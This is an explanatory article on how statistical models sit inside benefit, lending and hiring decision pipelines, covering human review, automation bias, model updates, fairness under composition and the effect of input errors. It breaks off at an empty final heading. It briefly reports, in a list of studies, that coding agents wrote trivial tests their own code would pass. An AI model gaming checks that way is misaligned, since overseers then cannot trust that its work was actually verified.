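# Algorithmic decisions inside larger processes: human review and the effect of input errors

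## What a decision pipeline is, and where a model sits in it

Banks, hospitals, benefit agencies and child-protection services use statistical models to score people on, for example, how likely they are to default on a loan or to have made an incorrect benefit claim. The model is usually one step in a larger process. Other systems supply its data, a cut-off determines how each case is handled given its score, and an employee often reviews the file before the organisation pays or refuses. A decision pipeline is this whole sequence, from recorded data through model, cut-off, review and action to appeal, considered as one system. Stages before the one under discussion are called upstream, and stages after it are called downstream.

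### One claim, from form to appeal

An invented example illustrates the stages. Ruth Adair earns £180 a week cleaning offices part time and applies for a benefit that tops up low earnings.

The first step is data entry, where a clerk copies Ruth's answers and the figures from her payslips into a record with fixed fields. The clerk can type £810 for £180, or enter a monthly wage as a weekly one. Ruth's earnings are entered correctly, but the address field still lists the flat she left in the spring.

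The agency's computer then uses her name and date of birth to find her in payroll and other government records, and produces a linked file. Matching can miss a record or attach a stranger's. Here it attaches a warehouse job at £150 a week that belongs to another Ruth Adair with the same date of birth. Real matching also fails in less obvious ways. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, compared Child Benefit claims with flight records. Parents who flew out of Northern Ireland but came home through the Republic of Ireland appeared to have left for good (Dunton, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026).

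Software uses the linked file to compute features, which are the numbers the model takes as input. One feature is the gap between declared and recorded weekly earnings. The code can introduce errors by dividing by the wrong number of weeks or filling a blank with a zero. In Ruth's case, it correctly subtracts the £180 declared from the £330 recorded, but the resulting gap of £150 is still false.

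The model turns the features into a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim is to be incorrect. Ruth's score is 71, but it would have been 30 without the stranger's job. This is an input error, which means that a model was given a wrong, missing or outdated value, though the model itself may be working as designed. A model can also misjudge a claim on perfect data, because past cases are an imperfect guide to new ones.

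Next, the pipeline compares the score with a cut-off, the value at which the treatment of a case changes. At this agency, claims that score below 60 go straight to payment and the rest go to a reviewer. Managers can set the cut-off badly, or leave it unchanged for years while the mix of claims changes.

The reviewer receives the file, in some offices with the score attached, and makes a decision. He can miss an error in the file or reject a sound claim on a hunch. Ruth's reviewer sees £150 a week of apparently undeclared pay, which looks like many real cases he has handled. He suspends her claim without noticing that the warehouse is two hundred miles from her home.

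Then a person or system acts on the decision, here by stopping a payment and sending a letter. A payment system can stop the wrong claim, and a letter can go astray. The letter asking Ruth to explain the second job goes to her old flat, so she loses several weeks because of an outdated address that had been harmless until then.

An appeal takes in the claimant's challenge and any new evidence, and either confirms the decision or reverses it. It fails when the claimant doesn't know there is anything to challenge, misses the deadline, or can't prove that something didn't happen or doesn't exist. Ruth finds out that her benefit has stopped when her rent payment bounces. She sends bank statements, and the agency restores the benefit eleven weeks after it stopped.

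The model worked as designed throughout. A high score was a reasonable output for a file that showed £150 of undeclared weekly pay. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems with a decision often originate outside the model, in the purposes people use it for and the assumptions they build in. They also include more stages in the process than the claim above does, starting with procurement and the definition of the problem, before any form exists, and ending with audit and disclosure.

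Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a pipeline of this kind for advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, the model uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee sees no risk rating and doesn't know that the model sent the case, and the department mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests. A claimant can appeal in the ordinary way or ask again. The model does not refuse requests automatically, but requests that no fraud control picks out go through to payment automatically. For those claimants, the low score and the other controls together determine the outcome, although DWP describes the process as involving no automated decision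 by the model.

### Counting the errors

In testing, a "positive" is a case that the model flags, even though being flagged is bad for a benefit claimant. A false positive is a correct claim that the model flags, like Ruth's, and a false negative is an incorrect claim that it does not flag.

Suppose 100 claims arrive and 20 of them are incorrect, so the base rate, the share of claims that are incorrect, is 20%. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports the same rate among the claims that DWP checked in 2024-25 under a programme called Targeted Case Review, though the rate among all claims may differ. Suppose also that the model flags 16 of the 20 incorrect claims and 8 of the 80 correct ones.

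| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Sound claims | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of incorrect claims that the model flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it does not flag, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. A reviewer who opens the 24 flagged claims will find a problem in 16 of them, or two in three.

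That last figure depends heavily on the base rate. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, checks 1,000 claims of which only 20 are incorrect, it flags 16 of those and 98 of the 980 sound claims. Only 16 of its 114 flags, about 14%, are right, and the reviewer spends most of the day on people who have done nothing wrong. An agency that knows only its model's sensitivity and specificity therefore doesn't know what share of its flags are right. That share can be low in practice. HMRC suspended 23,794 Child Benefit claims in the first rollout of its flight-data checks, and by April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

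Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. If the agency with 100 claims lowers its cut-off from 60 to 50, the model might flag 18 of the 20 incorrect claims and 20 of the 80 sound ones. Sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 75%. Whether that is an improvement depends on two things the model does not determine: how much harm a wrongly stopped payment does compared with a wrongly made one, and how many files the reviewers have time to open.

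All of these figures depend on someone knowing which claims were really incorrect, and that person often works inside the pipeline. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances model, counts a referral as correct when the human reviewer refuses payment, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant makes the model look more successful. Even by this generous measure, the errors fell unevenly across age groups. The model referred requests from some age groups more often than requests from the comparison group of 35- to 44-year-olds, yet reviewers upheld a smaller share of those referrals. DWP decided to retrain the model.

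### Four places for a person

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes human oversight to mean that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. One reason is that a person can be placed at several points in a pipeline, and each point exposes some errors and hides others.

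Some employees decide every case themselves with the score in view, as call screeners do at the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They see both false positives and false negatives, and can question a low score as well as a high one. They are much less likely to catch an error that the file and the score share. In Ruth's case, the file records the stranger's job as fact and the score reflects it, so the two seem to confirm each other.

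Other employees approve or reject an action that the system proposes, such as "suspend payment". They can spot a bad proposal if they can see the grounds for it and have time to read them. A better action that the system didn't propose is harder to notice, because they aren't shown it for comparison. When the system proposes nothing, an incorrect claim goes through without anyone deciding to approve it.

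A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can correct false positives but not false negatives. In the example with 100 claims, the reviewer receives 24 files, which don't include the 4 incorrect claims that the model passed. If the reviewer clears 6 of the 8 sound claims, that corrects three-quarters of the false positives, but the catch rate, meaning the share of all the model's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, is only 6 out of 12. Clearing all 8 would raise it only to 8 out of 12. Sending the reviewer some randomly chosen cases partly solves this, because a random sample contains claims that the model would have passed. DWP says it mixes in a control group to prevent human bias. The same cases also allow the model to be compared with random selection, and DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk.

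People who hear appeals see the narrowest range of cases, only those where somebody lost, found out, and had the energy to object. Nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so these reviewers again miss false negatives, along with the false positives of claimants who gave up. But an appeal brings in evidence from outside the pipeline. No earlier reviewer had Ruth's bank statements, the first document in her case that could expose the bad match. Appeals also come late. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, whereas Ruth had gone eleven weeks without money by the time her evidence counted.

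### Too much trust and too little

Two habits of judgement can keep a reviewer from correcting an error, even one he can see. Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong (an error of commission), or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the term to aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer makes an error of commission if he suspends a claim because of a high score while the payslip in front of him disproves it. He makes an error of omission if he approves a claim because the score is low and never opens the contradictory bank statement.

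Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit. People discount a model's output, typically after seeing it err, even where it is the better guide. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the habit in *Algorithm Aversion* and attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, written for the French data protection authority, treats the two habits as opposing forms of rigidity, blind acceptance and rejection on principle.

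An override is any human decision that departs from the model's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers defer to the model too readily or override it too often. Reviewers who override 2% of recommendations may be deferring blindly, or the model may be very good. Reviewers who override 40% may be careful or just stubborn. To tell which, we need to know whether the model was right in each case and what the reviewer could have seen.

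### Three questions about any pipeline

A component test measures the model alone on stored cases, with no reviewer and no action, whereas an end-to-end test measures the final decisions, or their outcomes, with every stage in place. Green and Chen (2019) described this difference early, in *Disparate Interactions*, under the name "algorithm-in-the-loop". They argued that when a tool merely advises a judge, its accuracy and fairness are "of only indirect concern" compared with its effect on what the judge decides. The name reverses the more familiar "human in the loop", which treats people as a means of improving the algorithm. Green and Chen write in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) that the outcome to evaluate is the human's decision.

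The effect of an input error on later steps is also hard to predict. Ruth's old address had no effect until a letter went out, while the bad match raised her score at once and then misled the reviewer. A mistyped digit in another claim might change the score by a point without changing the decision.

If a reviewer, a second reviewer and an appeal panel all read the same false payroll entries, they will tend to get the same claims wrong. Errors that coincide in this way are called correlated errors, and they make a second check less useful than its accuracy alone suggests.

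## Why a model's accuracy does not give the accuracy of the decisions

A new model can outperform the old one when tested alone and still lead to worse final decisions. This can happen with ordinary error rates if the reviewer adjusts to the tool.

### A better model and more wrongful suspensions

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are incorrect. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 400 of the incorrect claims and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. A reviewer opens all 1,350 flagged files and suspends the claims he believes are incorrect. He clears 70% of the false flags but suspends the other 285 sound claims, leaving those claimants without money they are owed. He also clears 10% of the true flags, so he suspends 360 incorrect claims. He never sees the 100 incorrect claims that the model missed, so the agency pays them regardless of his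 skill.

The agency then buys a model with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. The number of false flags halves, to 475. The reviewer hears that the new tool is good and reads the files less closely. He now clears only 30% of the false flags, and about 333 honest claimants lose their payments.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 950 | 475 |
| False flags that the reviewer clears | 665 | 142 |
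| Sound claims suspended | 285 | 333 |
| Incorrect claims that the reviewer clears by mistake | 40 | 40 |
| Incorrect claims that the model never flags | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs from the model alone | 1,050 | 575 |
| Wrong final decisions | 425 | 473 |

The model's accuracy rises from 89.5% to about 94.3%, while the accuracy of the final decisions falls from about 95.8% to 95.3%. A more trusting reviewer would probably also clear fewer true flags by mistake, which the table does not include. But even if he cleared none, 433 final decisions would be wrong, more than the 425 under the old model.

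This result depends on the assumption that the share of false flags the reviewer clears falls from 70% to 30%. If he had still cleared 70%, only about 143 honest claimants would have lost their payments. If he had cleared 40%, the new model's 475 false flags would have led to 285 wrongful suspensions, the same number as before. The new model also cuts his workload from 1,350 files to 875, so he could read each file more carefully. The agency can only find out whether he does by watching him work with the new model.

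### When review improves accuracy

A reviewer raises accuracy by correcting wrong outputs and lowers it by spoiling right ones, that is, by replacing a right output with a wrong decision. Review therefore improves accuracy only if

P(model wrong) × P(corrected | wrong) > P(model right) × P(spoiled | right)

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer puts right, and the right side is the share that he gets wrong after the model had them right.

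If a model flags 1,000 claims as incorrect and 800 of them are, 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer who clears half of the 200 correct claims and a tenth of the 800 incorrect ones fixes 100 of the model's errors but introduces 80 new ones. The share of right decisions rises only from 80% to 82%.

If the same reviewer receives 1,000 flags from a better model, of which 900 are right, he corrects 50 wrong flags and mistakenly overturns 90 right ones, so the share of right decisions falls from 90% to 86%. He is as good at his job as before, but he has fewer errors to find and more right flags to overturn by mistake. Because he is five times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one, he improves accuracy only when fewer than five in six flags (about 83%) are right. The agency still gets better decisions with the new model than with the old one (86% right against 82%), but on accuracy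 alone it would do better still without his review.

His override rate gives no warning of this: it merely falls from 18% to 14%.

Accuracy counts every error equally, and an agency may have good reason not to. Each term in the rule can carry a weight for the harm involved:

P(model wrong) × P(corrected | wrong) × harm avoided > P(model right) × P(spoiled | right) × harm caused

With the better model, the reviewer lowers accuracy because he restores 50 honest claimants' payments but lets 90 incorrect claims through. If stopping an honest claimant's payment does twice as much harm as paying an incorrect claim, he still prevents 100 units of harm and causes 90, so the agency should keep him. The break-even ratio is 1.8. With the older model, he raises accuracy by restoring 100 honest claimants' payments and letting 80 incorrect claims through, but he does more harm than good if paying an incorrect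 claim is more than 1.25 times as harmful as stopping an honest claimant's payment.

### Updates that upset what users have learned

The reviewer's rates of correcting and spoiling depend on what he knows about the model, although the rule treats them as fixed. Someone who has used a tool for a year has usually noticed where it fails, but an update can change where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

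In an online game that tested this idea, paid workers judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, but that earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. It might fail, for example, on every blue square.

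After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got an updated Marvin that was right 85% of the time. One group got a compatible update, which made only errors that the old Marvin had also made and now failed only on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which also failed on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Workers did better after the compatible update. After the incompatible update, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate, and they had to relearn its errors before their results settled.

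The payoffs explain how the loss can be so large. A worker who knows that Marvin fails only on blue squares accepts its answers on the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. The updated Marvin is wrong on 15% of objects, and in the extreme case none of these are blue squares. A worker who still accepts every answer except those on blue squares then accepts right answers on 65% of objects and wrong answers on 15%, and earns an average of 0.2 cents per object.

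The game was artificial, and the heavy penalty for wrong answers magnified the effect. But workers found out after every object whether they had gained or lost. A benefit reviewer, who may wait weeks for an appeal or never hear how a case ended, would probably take longer to relearn.

New errors of this kind are common when developers retrain a model in the usual way. Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and bad loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always gave better predictions, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data, so these figures may overstate the usual problem.

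Measurements on recent language models also show that updates bring new errors, though the size of the effect varies a great deal. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that grade how relevant search results are. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, yet it wrongly graded 5.7% of the items that the older version had graded correctly. For the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, the figure was 22.6%. Going back to an older model also brings errors, and a user who returned from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose 21.8% of the newer model's correct grades. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available while a model is answering could predict them, and found none that did so universally. None of this work involved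 a person who had learned the old model's habits, so the evidence that new errors mislead users still comes mainly from experiments like the Marvin game.

Developers can give up some accuracy to make a new model more compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues penalize the new model during training for every error that the old model did not make. Mild penalties reduce accuracy a little, and strong ones reduce it more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that protects a classifier's old categories when developers add new ones, but the classifier may learn the new ones less well.

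Telling users about an update may not be enough for them to judge whether it is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple grid game and then chose between its old and updated versions, after being warned that an update could make the agent worse. When it did, people who saw both versions play on the board where they had given their corrections chose correctly only 42.0% of the time. People who saw them play on a board chosen to show the difference were right 72.7% of the time. A benefit agency could do the equivalent by showing reviewers the claims on which the old and new models disagree most.

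People may also learn slowly from experience. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI's answers, learned each time whether the answer was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the estimate did not change. Biswas and colleagues point out that some changes of mind may have been too small for people to bother reporting, so the figure doesn't prove that they had stopped learning.

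Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. He imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before and one after an update, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor has no good way to choose between them. Similar patients can also get different diagnoses on the same day at two hospitals that have each retrained their copy of the system on local patients.

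### Repairs that make the whole worse

Downstream software, like the people in a pipeline, can adapt to a model's faults. Once it has, fixing those faults upstream causes problems.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 possible captions from those words alone, and a ranker chose the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one step at a time, fed the corrections back into the system, and had others judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

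| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: activity words only | 57.1% |
| Detector: object words only | 69.1% |
| Detector: all words | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three steps | 86.9% |

Correcting the activity words made the captions slightly worse. The language model could not use some of the correct words sensibly and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the list was corrected, the language model gave a bear in glasses too low a probability and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues use the term "non-monotonic error" for cases where improving one component's output makes the system's output worse.

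The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven captions in a thousand, which could be chance. People's corrections to the activity words brought no benefit, which is stronger evidence. The designers had also expected work on the detector to help most, but work on the ranker helped more. Still, most repairs helped. The three full repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points separately and 29.1 points together, slightly more than their sum. The problems came from particular combinations, which no test of the detector alone would have revealed.

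Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe the general problem from experience at Google. They sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a model's use of each input depends on all its other inputs. They warn that if another team supplies data that have always been slightly off, the model will have been trained to fit the error, and correcting the data without notice will disrupt its predictions.

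Correcting an input error can make decisions worse if the model was trained on data containing that error. Suppose a benefit agency's payroll feed converts monthly pay to weekly pay by dividing by four, although an average month has about 4.33 weeks. A claimant who earns and declares £180 a week has monthly pay of £780, so the feed shows £195, a gap of £15. The model was trained on such records and treats gaps of up to £25 as normal. Another claimant earns £200 a week but declares £180. The feed shows about £217, so the gap is about £37 and the model flags the claim. After somebody corrects the division, the feed shows the true £200, the gap shrinks to £20, and the model lets the claim through. The data are better and the model is unchanged, but the agency catches fewer incorrect claims until it retrains the model.

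Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of such data until someone has checked the new version, though the copy can go out of date. They also warn that improving one model in a system that combines several can make the whole system less accurate. Such systems often work well because their models make different mistakes, and the improved model's remaining errors may overlap more with those of the others. Sculley and colleagues base their advice on engineering experience rather than measurements.

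Measurements have since come from systems built around language models, mostly without a human reviewer:

- *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) assigned different models to different stages of designing optical chips. This improved the first stage, which extracts the required parts from a request, but not the share of designs that succeeded. The stage that selects components did worse than in any workflow with a single model, partly because it could not fit the earlier model's output into its template.
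- *QUIVER* (2026) reports on a working system with a stage that reordered search results before a language model wrote an answer. This stage varied about twice as much from run to run as the next most variable one. The team removed it, and the answers became better and more consistent. Tests of the stage alone would have shown it doing its job.
- *SWE-Cycle* (2026) compared coding agents on 489 programming problems, both as separate tasks and as one continuous job. Agents set up the software environment better in the continuous job, because running the code later exposed mistakes that they went back to fix. They wrote worse tests, often trivial ones that their own code would pass.

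The isolated scores in *SWE-Cycle* were too low for the early stage and too high for the late one, so a developer cannot account for the rest of the pipeline by subtracting a fixed amount from component scores. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a combined search system kept only 28% of the gains that its parts had shown separately. This figure isn't a controlled estimate of how much to discount component scores, because the parts tested separately were not exactly the ones in the combined system.

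Some methods for designing these systems assume that the problem does not arise. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) chooses a model for each step, and its mathematical analysis assumes that improving one step never harms the other steps or the whole system. That may be reasonable where steps barely interact, but it would have been wrong for the captioning system.

### Fair parts in an unfair process

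An agency may test its model for equal treatment of two groups, find no gap, and still run an unequal process. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows this with a numerical example, applied here to a lender. Half of the applicants in group A are strong and half are weak, while everyone in group B is average. The lender approves all strong applicants, 75% of average ones and 50% of weak ones, so both groups have a 75% approval rate.

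Now suppose everyone applies to two such lenders, who decide independently, and needs only one approval. A middling applicant fails only if both lenders refuse, which happens 6.25% of the time, so group B's success rate is 93.75%. In group A, the strong applicants always succeed and the weak ones succeed 75% of the time, so the group's success rate is 87.5%. The rates now differ because half of group A was already certain of approval and gained nothing from applying to a second lender.

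If applicants must instead pass both checks, as they might with a model followed by a reviewer, the gap reverses. Group B's rate falls to 56.25% and group A's to 62.5%. The lender would find equal rates for the two groups if it tested either check alone.

The gap does not by itself show unfairness. When applicants need approval from only one of two lenders, the difference in approval chances between strong and weak applicants shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25, so individuals get more similar treatment even as the group averages diverge. Dwork and Ilvento therefore distrust group averages when several decisions combine. They conclude that testing the components alone cannot reliably show whether a system is fair.

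In their main example, two advertisers compete for one space on a web page. Suppose a recruiter bids for 80% of qualified people. A seller of household goods bids for half of new mothers and a tenth of everyone else, and outbids the recruiter whenever both bid. New mothers then see the job advertisement 40% of the time and others see it 72% of the time, although the recruiter treats both groups alike. If the recruiter notices that too few women see the advertisement and bids more for women in general, the extra bids will mostly reach women who are not new mothers. The overall figures for men and women may then look equal while new mothers still see the advertisement less often.

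A human reviewer's own beliefs can undo a model's fairness. Removing gender from a model's inputs is a common way to prevent unequal treatment. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) analyzes what happens when the prediction goes to a reviewer who believes that men and women differ more than they do. A prediction that ignores gender can correct the reviewer's beliefs about people in general, but not about the difference between men and women.

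Suppose a decision-maker believes that the gap between two groups is 10 points when it is really 2. A model that ignores group membership predicts no gap and leaves this belief unchanged, so the decisions still have a gap of 10. A model that uses group membership predicts a gap of 2. If the decision-maker gives that prediction three times as much weight as their own belief, the decisions will have a gap of 4. The group-blind model looks fairer when the models are tested alone, because its predictions have a gap of 0 rather than 2, but it leads to less equal decisions.

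Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people estimated how well others had done on a maths test. Each participant saw the test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for other test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women below men on average, although the women had done better. When it covered only test-takers of the same gender, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary, but participants seem to have underrated women more because they didn't see that education and age relate to scores differently for men and women than because they had a low opinion of women. The experiment doesn't settle whether an agency should use gender in a model, since there may be other reasons to leave it out.

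### When there is time for only 300 cases

The example so far assumes that the reviewer opens every flagged file. If the agency can investigate only 300 of its 10,000 claims, the outcome depends on which claims the model ranks highest, and the model's average accuracy across all claims may be a poor guide to how well it picks those 300.

The less accurate of two models can lead to better decisions on the same claims. For example, model A might flag 400 of the 500 incorrect claims and 475 sound ones, an accuracy of about 94%, while model B flags 300 incorrect claims and 700 sound ones, an accuracy of 91%. But model B is very good at spotting the most blatant cases. Its 300 highest scores include 240 incorrect claims, while model A's include 160. A reviewer who checks only the top 300, and clears 70% of false flags and 10% of true ones, would stop 216 incorrect claims with model B and 144 with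 model A. He would wrongly suspend 18 sound claims with model B and 42 with model A. Raising model A's sensitivity would not change these results if the extra incorrect claims ranked below the top 300.

The better choice also depends on what happens to flagged claims that nobody has time to review. If the agency pays them, model B is better on both counts. If it freezes every flagged claim until someone reviews it, 640 honest claimants are left waiting under model B and 335 under model A. Changing the payment rule can therefore change which model is better, even if both models' scores stay the same.

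Limited capacity can also make decisions unfair. An agency that opens flagged files in order of arrival until it reaches 300 will investigate a claimant flagged early in the month but not an identical one flagged at the end. Dwork and Ilvento describe the same effect in hiring, where people with friends at a company hear of a job first and get interviews before the places run out. They show that if the whole list is known in advance, the organisation can shuffle it at random before applying a fair selection rule. They also prove that no method can guarantee fairness when decisions must be immediate, the total number of people is unknown and the order of arrival could be the worst possible.

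## How a small error in the input changes a decision

A wrong input value changes the decision only if it moves the score across the cut-off. Often it doesn't, so even a large error can leave the decision unchanged. A small error can still lead a lender to refuse a loan if the applicant's correct score is close to the cut-off.

### From a wrong value to a wrong score

For a small error,

change in score ≈ slope × input error

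The slope, the simplest measure of input sensitivity, is the number of points the score changes when the input rises by one unit. Ruth Adair's score rose from 30 to 71 when a stranger's job added £150 to the gap between her declared and recorded earnings, an average slope of about 0.27 points per pound.

The slope usually varies from case to case. Suppose Ruth's agency uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. If the curve passes through Ruth's two scores, an error of £10 adds about 2.9 points to a score of 50, 2.5 points to a score of 30 and only 0.6 points to a score of 5. The formula also becomes less accurate as errors grow. At Ruth's true score of 30, the slope is 0.24 points per pound, so the formula predicts that the £150 error will raise her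 score by 37 points, but it actually rose by 41.

One wrong value can affect several features. A wrong wage might change the earnings gap, the estimated hours of work and the share of income spent on rent, and these effects can add up or partly cancel. To measure the overall effect, an analyst has to change the wage in the record and recompute every feature that uses it.

In a model built from decision trees, a small input error can change the score more than a large one. A tree sorts claims by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap is more than £25, and gives the same score to all claims with the same answers. The score therefore stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them. If claims with a gap of £25 or less score 35 and those with a larger gap score 62, an error that turns £5 into £24 changes nothing, while one that turns £25 into £26 adds 27 points. A random forest averages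 many trees with different thresholds, which usually breaks one big jump into many small ones. An analyst who changes an input by £1 in a few files may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model is insensitive to that input. It is safer to test errors of the size that clerks and matching software actually make.

### From a wrong score to a different decision

Only cases near the cut-off can change sides because of a small error. If the errors are unrelated to the score,

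share of decisions changed ≈ density at the cut-off × mean absolute score error

The share of decisions changed by input errors is roughly the share of cases per point of score near the cut-off, multiplied by the average size of the error in points, whether it raises or lowers the score. An error that adds 1.5 points moves a claim over the cut-off only if its true score was less than 1.5 points below it, and an error that subtracts 1.5 points moves a claim under the cut-off only if its true score was less than 1.5 points above it. If 2% of claims fall within each point of score near the cut-off, 3% fall within the 1.5 points on either side, so errors with an average size of 1.5 points change about 3% of decisions.

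Input errors can change many decisions while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose a model scores 10,000 claims and flags those above a cut-off of 60. The scores are initially well calibrated, so 60% of claims with a score of 60 are incorrect. Errors then make half of the scores 1.5 points too high and half 1.5 points too low. As a result, the model flags 150 claims it would have let through and releases 150 it would have flagged. About 61 of the newly flagged claims are sound, as are about 59 of the newly released ones. Although 300 claimants get a different decision, the number of wrong decisions rises by only four or five, so accuracy falls by less than 0.05 percentage points.

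The formula works only when errors are small. If 1% of claims have scores that are wrong by 60 points and the rest are right, the mean error is 0.6 points. The formula then predicts that 1.2% of decisions will change, which is impossible when only 1% of claims contain an error. For rare, large errors like Ruth's, it is better to count the affected claims whose scores cross the cut-off.

### What enlarges an error and what hides it

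Many tools show users a band from 1 to 10 instead of an exact score. Banding hides an error that stays within a band, but an error that crosses a boundary moves the case into a different band. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the tool divides them into ten equal bands. Each point on the scale then holds 1% of cases, so a mean error of 1.5 points moves about 1.5% of cases across each of the nine boundaries and puts about 13.5% in the wrong band. The user can't tell which cases these are, because a score that only just reached band 7 looks the same as one in the middle of it.

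Random errors tend to raise the result when a tool uses only the highest of several scores. Suppose a tool scores each child in a household and shows the maximum. Three children all have a true score of 50, and each recorded score is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. The maximum is 55 unless all three errors are downward, which happens one time in eight, so the household scores 53.75 on average. A household with one such child averages 50, and one with six averages almost 55. Larger families thus get higher scores on average, even though the errors average zero for each child. But if one child's true score is 80 and two siblings' true scores are 50, the errors in the siblings' scores don't affect the maximum.

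Zeros that stand for missing values do more damage, since zero is often a meaningful value. A lender may record the months since a customer's last missed payment and leave the field blank for people who have never missed one. If software fills the blank with a zero, the most reliable customers get the same value as people who missed a payment this month. A check for impossible values won't catch this. If the training data contained the same zeros, the model may have learned to give customers with a zero a middling score. If the zeros began after training, the reliable customers get the full penalty for a recent missed payment. In Ruth's agency, the same mistake would work in the claimant's favour, because a missing payroll record entered as £0 could hide an undeclared job.

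Missing values also tend to be more common among particular kinds of people. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with missing values in more than 1,100 columns. For 91% of those columns, they could predict very accurately from a person's other answers whether a value would be missing. Some values may be missing deliberately, because a census need not ask everyone every question, but an agency that assumes its missing values are random is probably wrong.

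A single fault can shift many scores in the same direction. If all 10,000 scores in the earlier example are 1.5 points too high, the model flags 300 more claims and clears none that it would otherwise have flagged. About 122 of the 300 are sound, but accuracy still rises by about half a percentage point because the other 59% are incorrect. An agency that tracks only accuracy would mistake the fault for an improvement. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's annual income across the year, also had a fault that affected many cases.

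### One answer on a parole questionnaire

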